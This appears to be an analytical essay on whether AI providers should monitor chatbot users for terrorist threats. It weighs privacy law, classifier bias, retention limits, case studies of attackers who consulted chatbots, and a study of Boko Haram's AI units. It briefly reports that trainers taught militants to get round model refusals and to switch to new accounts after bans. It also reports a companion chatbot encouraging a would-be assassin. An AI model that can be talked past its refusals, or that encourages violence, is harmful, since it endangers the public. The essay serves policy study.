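The EU's Court of Justice dealt more directly with searching large populations for rare dangers in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), which concerned software that checks airline passengers' records for signs of terrorism and serious crime. Human review found that at least five of every six people the software flagged in 2018 and 2019 were false matches. The court let the screening continue within strict limits, including human review of each match before the authorities act on it. It also ruled out self-learning systems that change their own criteria, partly because it might be impossible to explain why they flagged a person. A state that required AI providers to screen everyone with an unexplainable classifier would probably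 face the same objection.

When a provider monitors its users voluntarily, the main constraint is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 5 requires companies to collect personal data for specified purposes, use only what they need and keep it no longer than necessary, but it sets no fixed retention period. A provider can probably justify keeping a flagged threat for an investigation more easily than keeping every user's chats in case one of them matches a poster found in a closed group.

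Every use of personal data also needs a legal basis, and providers often rely on their "legitimate interests". In *Meta Platforms v. Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a commercial company can't in principle use this basis to collect and share data to help prevent and prosecute crime, because that isn't part of its business. However, recital 50 of the GDPR recognises a legitimate interest in reporting possible crimes to the authorities in individual cases. Together, these make it easier for a provider to justify reporting one alarming user to the police than building an archive for them. Protecting somebody's life is a separate legal basis.

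Monitoring for extremism raises a legal problem that monitoring for fraud doesn't. Article 9 of the GDPR gives extra protection to data that reveal political opinions or religious beliefs, and the Court of Justice has held that this includes data that reveal them indirectly. A score for "jihadist sympathies" probably qualifies. The company would then need one of the article's narrow exceptions, which don't include a general interest in safety. Scoring requests for specific threats or weapons instructions is legally safer and more accurate.

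Sharing misuse scores between companies can also create legal risk. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the EU Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if a lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, if a messaging service banned people mainly because of an AI provider's misuse score, the provider might be responsible for the decision, at least where the ban seriously affected those people.

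In 2024, Britain's Information Commissioner's Office advised services that moderate content to use no more personal information than a decision requires. This protects privacy but can conflict with accuracy. The lion poster can't be judged without its context, so a service would have a reason to look at the surrounding conversation. That reason would be weaker for a picture that already contained an explicit threat.

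Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires a hosting service to inform the authorities if it becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens somebody's life or safety. This duty clearly covers services that store users' posts, but lawyers have disagreed about whether it covers private conversations with a chatbot.

### US law

The Stored Communications Act generally forbids services that carry or store the public's communications from disclosing their contents. An exception in Section 2702 allows disclosure, but doesn't compel it, if the company believes in good faith that an emergency "involving danger of death or serious physical injury" requires disclosure without delay. The 2001 version referred to "immediate danger", but Congress removed "immediate" in 2002. A company that waits for proof of an imminent attack therefore applies a stricter test than the statute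 does, although a worrying account with no sign of urgency may still fall outside the exception. Courts have not settled how the Act applies to chatbots.

The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government but not by private companies, unless a company acts as the government's agent. Courts decide whether it did mainly by looking at how far officials encouraged or took part in the search and whether the company had its own reasons for it. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court treated railway companies' drug tests as government searches even where federal rules authorised but did not require them, because the government had strongly encouraged the tests and wanted the results.

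If a law required providers to search for extremists, defendants could argue that the providers had searched on the state's behalf without a warrant, and courts might exclude the evidence. The federal law on child sexual abuse material avoids part of this problem by requiring companies to report what they find while stating that they don't have to look for it.

Whether police need a warrant to view flagged material can depend on whether anyone at the company has already viewed it. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software had matched four email attachments to known abuse images, but no Google employee had opened them. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that police needed a warrant to open them. The Sixth Circuit had reached the opposite result in *United States v. Miller* (2020), because a hash match made the contents virtually certain. A classifier's guess about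 a new poster does not provide that certainty. Fully automated monitoring protects users' privacy from the provider's staff, but it could mean that police need a warrant before they look at what the software flagged.

### Silence and unequal errors

Some people avoid lawful subjects when they think somebody is watching, which researchers call a *chilling effect*. Jonathon Penney (2016) found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell suddenly, by about a fifth or more, after Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about US surveillance. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found that people in several countries also became less likely to search Google for terms they thought might get them into trouble with the US government.

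Nearly all readers of an encyclopedia article about al-Qaeda are harmless, so most of the lost views were probably lawful. But these studies measured the response to a sudden scandal about government surveillance. Users may react less to a chatbot's safety rules, which few of them read, and more to an arrest in the news. No comparable study has measured what people stopped asking chatbots after the Florida arrest.

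Mistakes also affect some groups more than others. Maarten Sap and colleagues (2019) found that classifiers trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets by African Americans as offensive compared with other tweets. The classifiers learned these mistakes from the people who labeled their training data. In 2024 Meta's Oversight Board reported that the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr", led to more removals than any other word or phrase on Meta's platforms. The word has several meanings, and the board recommended ending the blanket ban on using it for people Meta considered dangerous.

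Moderation can remove legitimate posts in one language while leaving up threats in another. A 2022 review by BSR found that Meta had removed too much Arabic content during the 2021 fighting in Israel and Gaza, while it had no classifier for hostile speech in Hebrew. An extremism classifier that confuses religious language with support for terrorism would repeat this problem, and prayer groups and people translating the news would be among the first affected.

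### The arguments for and against monitoring

The best argument for monitoring by providers is that sometimes nobody else can notice a threat. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the US think tank CSIS, predicts that AI will reinforce the existing trend towards violence by lone actors. Someone planning alone has no fellow group member who might report them, but may describe the plan to a chatbot. The provider already processes the conversation to answer it, so checking it for specific threats is less intrusive than placing a scanner on every phone. If these checks prevent even a few murders, a small number of wrongly blocked answers is acceptable.

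The provider must monitor hundreds of millions of people to find a handful of misusers, and the most determined misusers can switch to open-weight models. On 26 May 2026, the model-sharing site Hugging Face offered 368,944 text-generation models for anyone to download, according to CSIS. The archive of other users' chats could also outlast the policy that justified it, and a later government could demand the chats for other purposes.

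The first argument supports checking live requests for serious and specific threats, then having people review the few that remain. It gives much less support to storing everyone's conversations for years, because most of the benefit comes from acting before an attack. The objection about archives is therefore persuasive against long retention, but much less so against a classifier that discards harmless requests immediately.

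### Measures that narrow the gap

Short retention works best when its length depends on the evidence of misuse. A provider could delete unflagged API requests after 30 days, as Anthropic and OpenAI generally do, and keep a flagged exchange until an investigation and any appeal have ended. It could delete the classifier's score at the same time as the text. The provider could then no longer trace some posters that surface late, but tracing a poster is rarely urgent if it took four months to surface.

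Access to user data can also expand in stages, from software to a few reviewers and only then to the police. Anthropic lets only a few approved reviewers see retained business data for its most capable models, and it records each access in a log the reviewers can't alter. OpenAI can withdraw a customer's zero-retention terms to investigate severe risks and then have people read flagged requests, but it promises to notify the customer in writing first. This notice protects honest businesses but could also alert a customer who is misusing the model.

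Auditors should check error rates separately for each language, using enough harmless chats to detect a difference. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless English chats and 0.2% of harmless Arabic ones. A test with 10,000 chats in each language would produce about 10 and 20 false flags, a gap that could easily be chance. With 100,000 in each, the counts would be about 100 and 200, which is clear evidence of a problem. Volunteers and specialists could supply the test chats, so auditors would not need to read customers' conversations.

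Users also need to be told about a decision and have a way to challenge it. Immediate notice is appropriate for a blocked answer or a ban, but it could ruin a police investigation. Under US wiretap law, courts must normally ensure that people named in an order are notified within 90 days of its end, though a judge can agree to a delay. A provider could similarly wait to notify a user until the police have closed the case. If the provider keeps no content, an appeal may depend on the user's own copy of the chat, so users should be able to download a flagged conversation before it is deleted.

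## Where warning signs appeared in attack and mobilisation cases

The loss of privacy from monitoring would be easier to accept if the methods could have caught real attackers, and in some recent cases a provider had useful evidence before the violence. But the attackers who consulted chatbots mostly did so alone, and the best-known attacks connected with closed groups involved little or no AI. None of the six cases in the table is a clear example of AI output circulating in a closed group and leading to violence.

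| Case | Known use of AI | Closed group | Early warning, and who could see it | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas, January 2025 | Questions about explosives, ammunition and fireworks law | None known | The questions (OpenAI); erratic behaviour (his wife) | Scoring the whole account, then a very fast referral |
| Florida State University, April 2025 | Questions about guns and the campus | None known | The questions (OpenAI); extreme views (other students) | Scoring the whole account |
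| Palm Springs, May 2025 | Questions about explosives | Fringe forums, not known to be closed | Chemical purchases (sellers); forum posts (other users); the questions (AI provider) | Reports from sellers or forum users; a classifier for explosives |
| Pirkkala, May 2025 | Hundreds of queries, some about injuring people | None known | The queries (AI provider) | Scoring the whole account |
| Buffalo, May 2022 | None known | Private Discord server | A threat at school (teachers and police); a written plan (Discord) | Discord scanning text on its servers |
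| Terrorgram, to 2024 | Little or none known | Telegram channels and private chats | Calls for attacks (members, Telegram, infiltrators) | Undercover officers; reports from members and analysts |

The last column shows where usable evidence existed, judged with hindsight. It does not show that anybody would have found that evidence among millions of harmless accounts.

### Attackers who asked a chatbot

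On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army special forces soldier, blew up a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. He died and six other people were hurt. Police found that he had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona (Fortune, 2025). The sheriff, Kevin McMahill, called the use of generative AI a "game-changer" (Michigan Public, 2025), which seems too strong. OpenAI told Scripps News that ChatGPT had given him information already public on the internet and had warned him against harmful or illegal activities.

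An output classifier might have picked up those warnings, but OpenAI would have had little time to act. In its summary of the police's 78-page review, The Black Vault, a site that publishes government documents, reports that Livelsberger rented the truck on 28 December and bought guns and fireworks in the days before the attack. South Korean police took eight days to reach the man who had threatened Anthropic, which would have been too slow here.

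Investigators recovered Livelsberger's chat history from one of his phones, and the digital evidence helped confirm that he acted alone. Outsiders know much less about his motives, because the Department of Defense classified his manifesto on 9 January and the local investigation ended.

The Palm Springs case left more time to intervene. On 17 May 2025 Guy Edward Bartkus, who believed that people should not be born without their consent, died when he detonated a car bomb at a fertility clinic in California. The Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support* describes records from an unnamed AI chat application showing that Bartkus had researched explosives in January, almost four months before the attack. If the provider had flagged the conversation and called the police, officers could have visited him well before May.

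Warning signs probably appeared before the chat. Prosecutors alleged that Daniel Park, who shared Bartkus's views, had bought and shipped explosive ingredients to him from October 2022 onwards, according to SAN's *Fertility clinic bombing suspect dies in federal custody*. A seller might therefore have noticed something more than two years before the AI provider could have. *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs* (Ding, Tucker and Offenhartz, 2025) reported that the two men met in fringe online forums. Park also tried to recruit other people online, according to NBC Palm Springs' *New Details Emerge About Second Suspect in Palm Springs Fertility Clinic Bombing* (2025). Some of those people may have had the best chance of recognising and reporting what the two men believed. Park died in custody within weeks of his arrest, so no court tested the allegations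 against him.

In Pirkkala, Finland, a 16-year-old boy stabbed three 14-year-old girls at a school in May 2025. A court convicted him of three attempted murders but imposed no punishment because a psychiatric evaluation had found him not criminally responsible. MCAC's *School stabber convicted of three counts of attempted murder*, a news report shared by a police intelligence centre in Maryland, reports that, according to police, the boy had made hundreds of AI searches before the attack, some about how to injure people. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1489* separates this evidence from a claim, in a manifesto attributed to him, that he had used ChatGPT. The police evidence is stronger, since attackers sometimes write manifestos to impress an audience.

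Adding up flags across the whole account could have helped here. Suppose the boy sent 300 queries and a classifier had only a 2% chance of flagging each one. His account would get about six flags on average, while a harmless account with 300 queries and a 0.1% false-positive rate would get 0.3. If the provider reviewed every account with at least three flags, it would have about a 94% chance of reviewing the boy's account, assuming independent errors. It would also review about 3,600 of every million equally busy harmless accounts, so reviewers would have to distinguish the boy from users such as crime writers and medical students.

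The shooting at Florida State University on 17 April 2025 killed two people. Prosecutors charged a student, Phoenix Ikner, and court filings list more than 200 of his messages with ChatGPT as evidence. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, said the messages included questions about guns and about when and where the campus was busy. He opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI in April 2026. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given factual answers available from public sources and had not encouraged violence. The company also said it had found the account after the shooting and passed the information to police; identifying the account at that stage was much easier, as at Tumbler Ridge, than acting on it before the attack.

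A question about when a student union is busy is ordinary, and many Americans ask about guns. The combination is more worrying, but it could still come from a student who works at the union and hunts at weekends. A fellow student of Ikner's told reporters that a discussion club had asked him to leave because of his extreme political views. OpenAI did not have the club's information about Ikner, and the club had not seen his questions.

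The attackers in these four cases apparently wanted the AI's answers for their own use, so a watermark or phone scanner would not have helped. Reports from group members would have helped only in Palm Springs, where the people with something to report had learned it from Park and Bartkus rather than from an AI output.

These cases also don't show how much the chatbots contributed. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) cites research by Broekaert and Webber finding that documented plots involving commercial AI tools increased significantly during 2025. Some increase was almost inevitable as ordinary use grew. If 40% of people of an attacker's age use a chatbot regularly, about 40% of attackers will leave chatbot records even if the tools make no difference. Police have also learned to look for such records. A provider can still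 use the conversations as warnings even if the chatbot didn't contribute to the plot.

### Closed groups with little or no AI

The Buffalo attacker left a far more detailed warning, but on Discord rather than with an AI company. On 14 May 2022 he killed ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. For months he had kept a diary of his plans on a private Discord server. According to Discord, nobody else saw the diary until about 30 minutes before the attack, when he invited a small group to read it. About 15 people accepted, and there is no public record that any of them called the police.

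Discord could read the diary, and a classifier that looked for specific plans to kill people might have flagged it months earlier. To do this, Discord would have had to scan a space with one member, which most people would regard as private. The diary's readers could have reported it, but by the time they saw it they had only half an hour. The earlier estimates of how likely a group is to report a threat assume that its members see the threat in time.

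There was also an offline warning in June 2021, 11 months before the attack, when the attacker wrote at school that he wanted to commit a murder-suicide. Teachers reported the threat, and the police took him for a mental health evaluation, after which he went home. This is a reason for caution about lowering the threshold for referrals, because without new evidence, a report from a chatbot company might have produced the same result.

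Terrorgram, a network of Telegram channels and chats that promoted white-supremacist violence, is the more important case for persuasion. Its members wrote and shared publications that encouraged attacks, and honoured mass killers as "saints". In September 2024 US prosecutors charged two alleged leaders, Dallas Humber and Matthew Allison, with offences including soliciting hate crimes and the murder of federal officials. In the indictment, prosecutors linked the network to several attacks and plots, including the murder of two people outside an LGBTQ bar in Bratislava, Slovakia, in October 2022. The attacker had thanked Terrorgram in his manifesto.

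Much of Terrorgram's material was visible to outsiders, and Telegram could technically also read the private chats. In one of the plots that prosecutors linked to the network, the suspect had been talking to an undercover officer for months before police arrested him in July 2024. A model provider could have contributed almost nothing to detection, because people wrote the main publications themselves, mostly before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

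### Boko Haram's AI units

The most detailed evidence of organised terrorist use of AI comes from a study of Boko Haram in Nigeria that Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge published on 10 July 2026 (full title in ASIS's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*). She held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of the group's two rival factions. One is Islamic State's West Africa Province (ISWAP), and the other is known as JAS, from the initials of its Arabic name.

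According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, interviewees described the use of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek before, during and after operations. Both factions had set up specialist AI units behind the front line. These units queried the models, turned the answers into advice for commanders, and managed accounts and paid subscriptions with help from Islamic State-linked contacts outside Nigeria. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools and had to pass their questions upwards.

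Former ISWAP members said that foreign operatives had trained selected commanders in person between 2023 and 2025. Around 30 to 50 leaders and fighters attended one session. The trainers provided laptops and taught people how to write prompts and get round refusals. JAS members described training through different jihadist contacts. A former commander told Juelich that he first saw OpenAI's logo at one of these workshops, in 2023 or 2024 (Chow, 2026, *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks*).

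The accounts contradict the common view that jihadist groups are slow to adopt AI and use it mainly for propaganda. Two factions that have fought each other gave similar descriptions, which makes it less likely that a few people invented the story. Juelich had also worked on Boko Haram for almost a decade, which adds to the accounts' credibility. She said in MCAC's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026), another shared news report, that getting people to talk still took a lot of trust-building.

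All the evidence is testimony, and the 57 interviews were with only 27 people, so they are not 57 independent accounts. The interviewees were recalling events from months or years earlier, and those who had received technical help from foreign trainers may not remember which ideas came from a trainer and which from a chatbot. One former member said that advice from AI had made the group's bombs more powerful, but nobody has compared the bombs, and the trainers could have provided the same knowledge.

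Selection is also a problem, because everyone in the sample had left the group and was willing to speak to a researcher. ADF Magazine describes interviewees who were mid-level commanders and technical specialists, the people most likely to have used the tools or seen others use them. They were well placed to describe how an AI unit worked, but their accounts can't show what share of Boko Haram's operations involved one. Former members may also exaggerate to seem important or play down their own part in the violence.

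Even the dates are somewhat uncertain, because the published accounts differ. The Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) dates the interviews to 2025 and 2026, and Chow's account is consistent with this. Small Wars Journal puts most of them in 2023 and 2024, which may instead be when the training sessions took place. ADF Magazine says the interviewees were last involved in 2024, while Chow reports AI use until mid-2025. The dates matter because the models and their safeguards changed a great deal in those years. Juelich did not test whether the same methods would work against the latest safeguards.

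Provider logs would help settle some of these questions, but there were none to check the testimony against. OpenAI and Anthropic described their policies and safeguards to the Washington Examiner but did not say in the published replies whether they had found the accounts. Searching now would be difficult. Under Anthropic's current rules, for example, it could have deleted the text of a chat flagged in early 2024, though it might still have the classifier's score. If a provider found matching accounts, it could check the dates, what people had asked and how often the model refused, but not whether anyone had used the answers.

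Rebecca Hersman, a national security specialist, has proposed a centre where cleared officials and company representatives could combine such evidence without making it public. That would be a sensible way to check Juelich's findings. For example, an interviewee's approximate date for a training session could narrow the search to accounts that became active together around then.

Account linking is also more likely to work against an organisation like this than against a lone attacker. A few people sent questions on behalf of many, so their accounts should have contained an unusual concentration of requests about weapons and tactics. Contacts abroad paid for subscriptions, so some accounts may have shared payment details. Interviewees said that trained users moved to other accounts when a provider blocked one, so a ban would achieve little unless the provider also found the replacements.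 The methods for messaging apps would not have worked, because much of the knowledge spread by word of mouth in camps.

### How much AI changes terrorism

Before Juelich's study appeared, several terrorism scholars had argued that people overstate what generative AI does for terrorists. They accept that AI makes propaganda and research faster and cheaper, but find little evidence that it provides new capabilities. Their main historical argument is that terrorists adopt new communication technology early but prefer cheap, familiar and reliable means of attack. Attackers were using knives and vehicles while governments were warning about terrorist cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. They also point out that money spent on an imagined AI threat can't be spent on other counterterrorism work.

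Researchers disagree about how much terrorist groups have adopted AI. The sceptics described terrorist use so far as mostly small-scale and of little consequence, and cited the view that jihadists lacked an operational need for AI. Juelich's interviewees reported such a need and said their leaders had invested in meeting it. The sceptics also treated poor internet access as an obstacle, noting that only 13% of people in Chad, which borders the area where Boko Haram operates, were online in 2025. But an organisation that sends its questions through a small unit needs only a few connections. Juelich's evidence on adoption seems better because she spoke to people from inside the organisation, while most earlier researchers had to rely on what groups posted online.

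The two sides disagree less about what AI achieves than their tone suggests. Juelich does not measure how much AI improved Boko Haram's capabilities or claim that it enabled attacks that were otherwise impossible. One former fighter told her that AI had taught the group to send 20 fighters on some missions where it had once sent 200. If this is true, it is an important improvement in a conventional attack, and the sceptics could reasonably call it an efficiency gain. But more efficient attacks can still kill people, so providers have little reason to relax even if AI has not transformed terrorism.

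*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) takes a position between the two. It accepts research suggesting that AI lowers the knowledge barrier to catastrophic terrorism, but points out that knowledge has rarely been the only obstacle. A group also needs materials and organisation, and one that depends on local people for recruits and money may not want to alienate them with indiscriminate killing. This argument applies better to chemical and biological weapons than to the everyday problems that Boko Haram's units reportedly solved. A group that already has weapons, fighters and a willingness to kill may gain more from slightly better planning than a lone beginner would from a long technical answer.

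Researchers could measure the effect by comparing Boko Haram's attacks before and after the training sessions, and by comparing camps that received training with camps that did not. They would have to allow for anything else the foreign trainers taught, such as the use of drones. Until somebody does this, there is fairly good evidence that organised groups use AI for operations, but poor evidence on how many more people they kill as a result.

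The study's most useful finding for detection is the kind of help members wanted. Juelich told the Washington Examiner that AI worked as an "operational assistant" for whatever questions came up. Many of those questions would look harmless in isolation, and Tech Against Terrorism found that models were far more likely to help with operational security than with explosives. A provider whose classifiers focus on the most catastrophic weapons would miss many of these requests.

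### Whether shared AI propaganda has caused violence

Boko Haram's members had joined an armed group before they used AI, and the four attackers who consulted chatbots apparently did so to get information. These cases therefore provide almost no evidence about whether AI-made material shared in a group can persuade somebody to become violent.

A chatbot can also persuade its user in private. Jaswant Singh Chail went to Windsor Castle with a crossbow on Christmas Day 2021, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had discussed the plan with a chatbot that he treated as his girlfriend, and it encouraged him, although he may well have gone to Windsor without its encouragement. A court later convicted him of treason. Jonathan Hall, who reviews Britain's terrorism laws, has drawn attention to the case. *The Terrorism Acts in 2023* (Hall, 2025) examines seven categories of harm that terrorists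 might cause with generative AI. The provider had Chail's whole exchange with the chatbot, so it could have detected the danger without knowing anything about a group.

If the same encouragement came from an AI-made video in a closed group, investigators would have to establish that the attacker saw the video, that a model made it, and that it changed what he did. They might establish the first two from the attacker's phone and a watermark. The third is much harder because people who already want to commit violence look for material that praises it, so propaganda on an attacker's phone doesn't show whether it came before the intent. None of the cases above meets even the first two requirements.

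There is better evidence that propaganda made by people has contributed to attacks. The Bratislava attacker credited Terrorgram, and the Buffalo attacker wrote that material on 4chan had radicalised him. Their statements deserve some weight, but attackers also write for an audience, and the Buffalo attacker copied much of his manifesto from an earlier killer's. Besides material to read or watch, Terrorgram offered a community, which an AI-generated poster does not provide by itself. Its members talked to one another and praised attackers, and a recruit could expect people he knew to regard him as a "saint" if he carried out an attack.

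Experiments show that AI text can change opinions. Josh Goldstein and colleagues (2024) gave US adults either real propaganda articles from foreign influence campaigns or articles on the same subjects written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Among people who read neither, about 24% agreed with the articles' main claims. The figure was 47% among those who read the originals and 44% among those who read GPT-3's versions. Newer models probably write better than GPT-3. But agreeing with a claim in a survey is very different from attacking someone, and the participants were not members of a group that already shared the propagandist's views.

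The sceptics add that people filter messages through their existing beliefs and social ties, and that attention is scarce when everyone can produce unlimited content. These are good reasons to doubt that ten times as many posters would produce ten times as many recruits, but they are weaker for a closed group of 40, where the members have already chosen to pay attention and a friend posts the picture.

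The lack of a documented case doesn't show that there is no effect. The videos in ISD's Slop Jihad report had 5.4 million views. If every view came from a different person and the videos moved one viewer in five million to violence, they would cause about one attack. Investigators might never connect that attack with a cartoon the attacker had watched months before, and researchers could not detect one extra attack in national figures. The public evidence is too weak to show whether the effect is zero or large enough to matter.

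Better evidence would have to come from seized phones. For each new attacker, police could record which AI-made items were on the phone, when they arrived and whether a person or an app had sent them. They could then compare these records with those from the phones of members of the same groups who never became violent. Even a few dozen comparisons would help show whether attackers had seen more of the material than the other members or had merely been in the same chats. The comparison would be intrusive, since it requires reading the messages of people who committed no violence, so courts would probably have to limit it to phones police had already seized lawfully.
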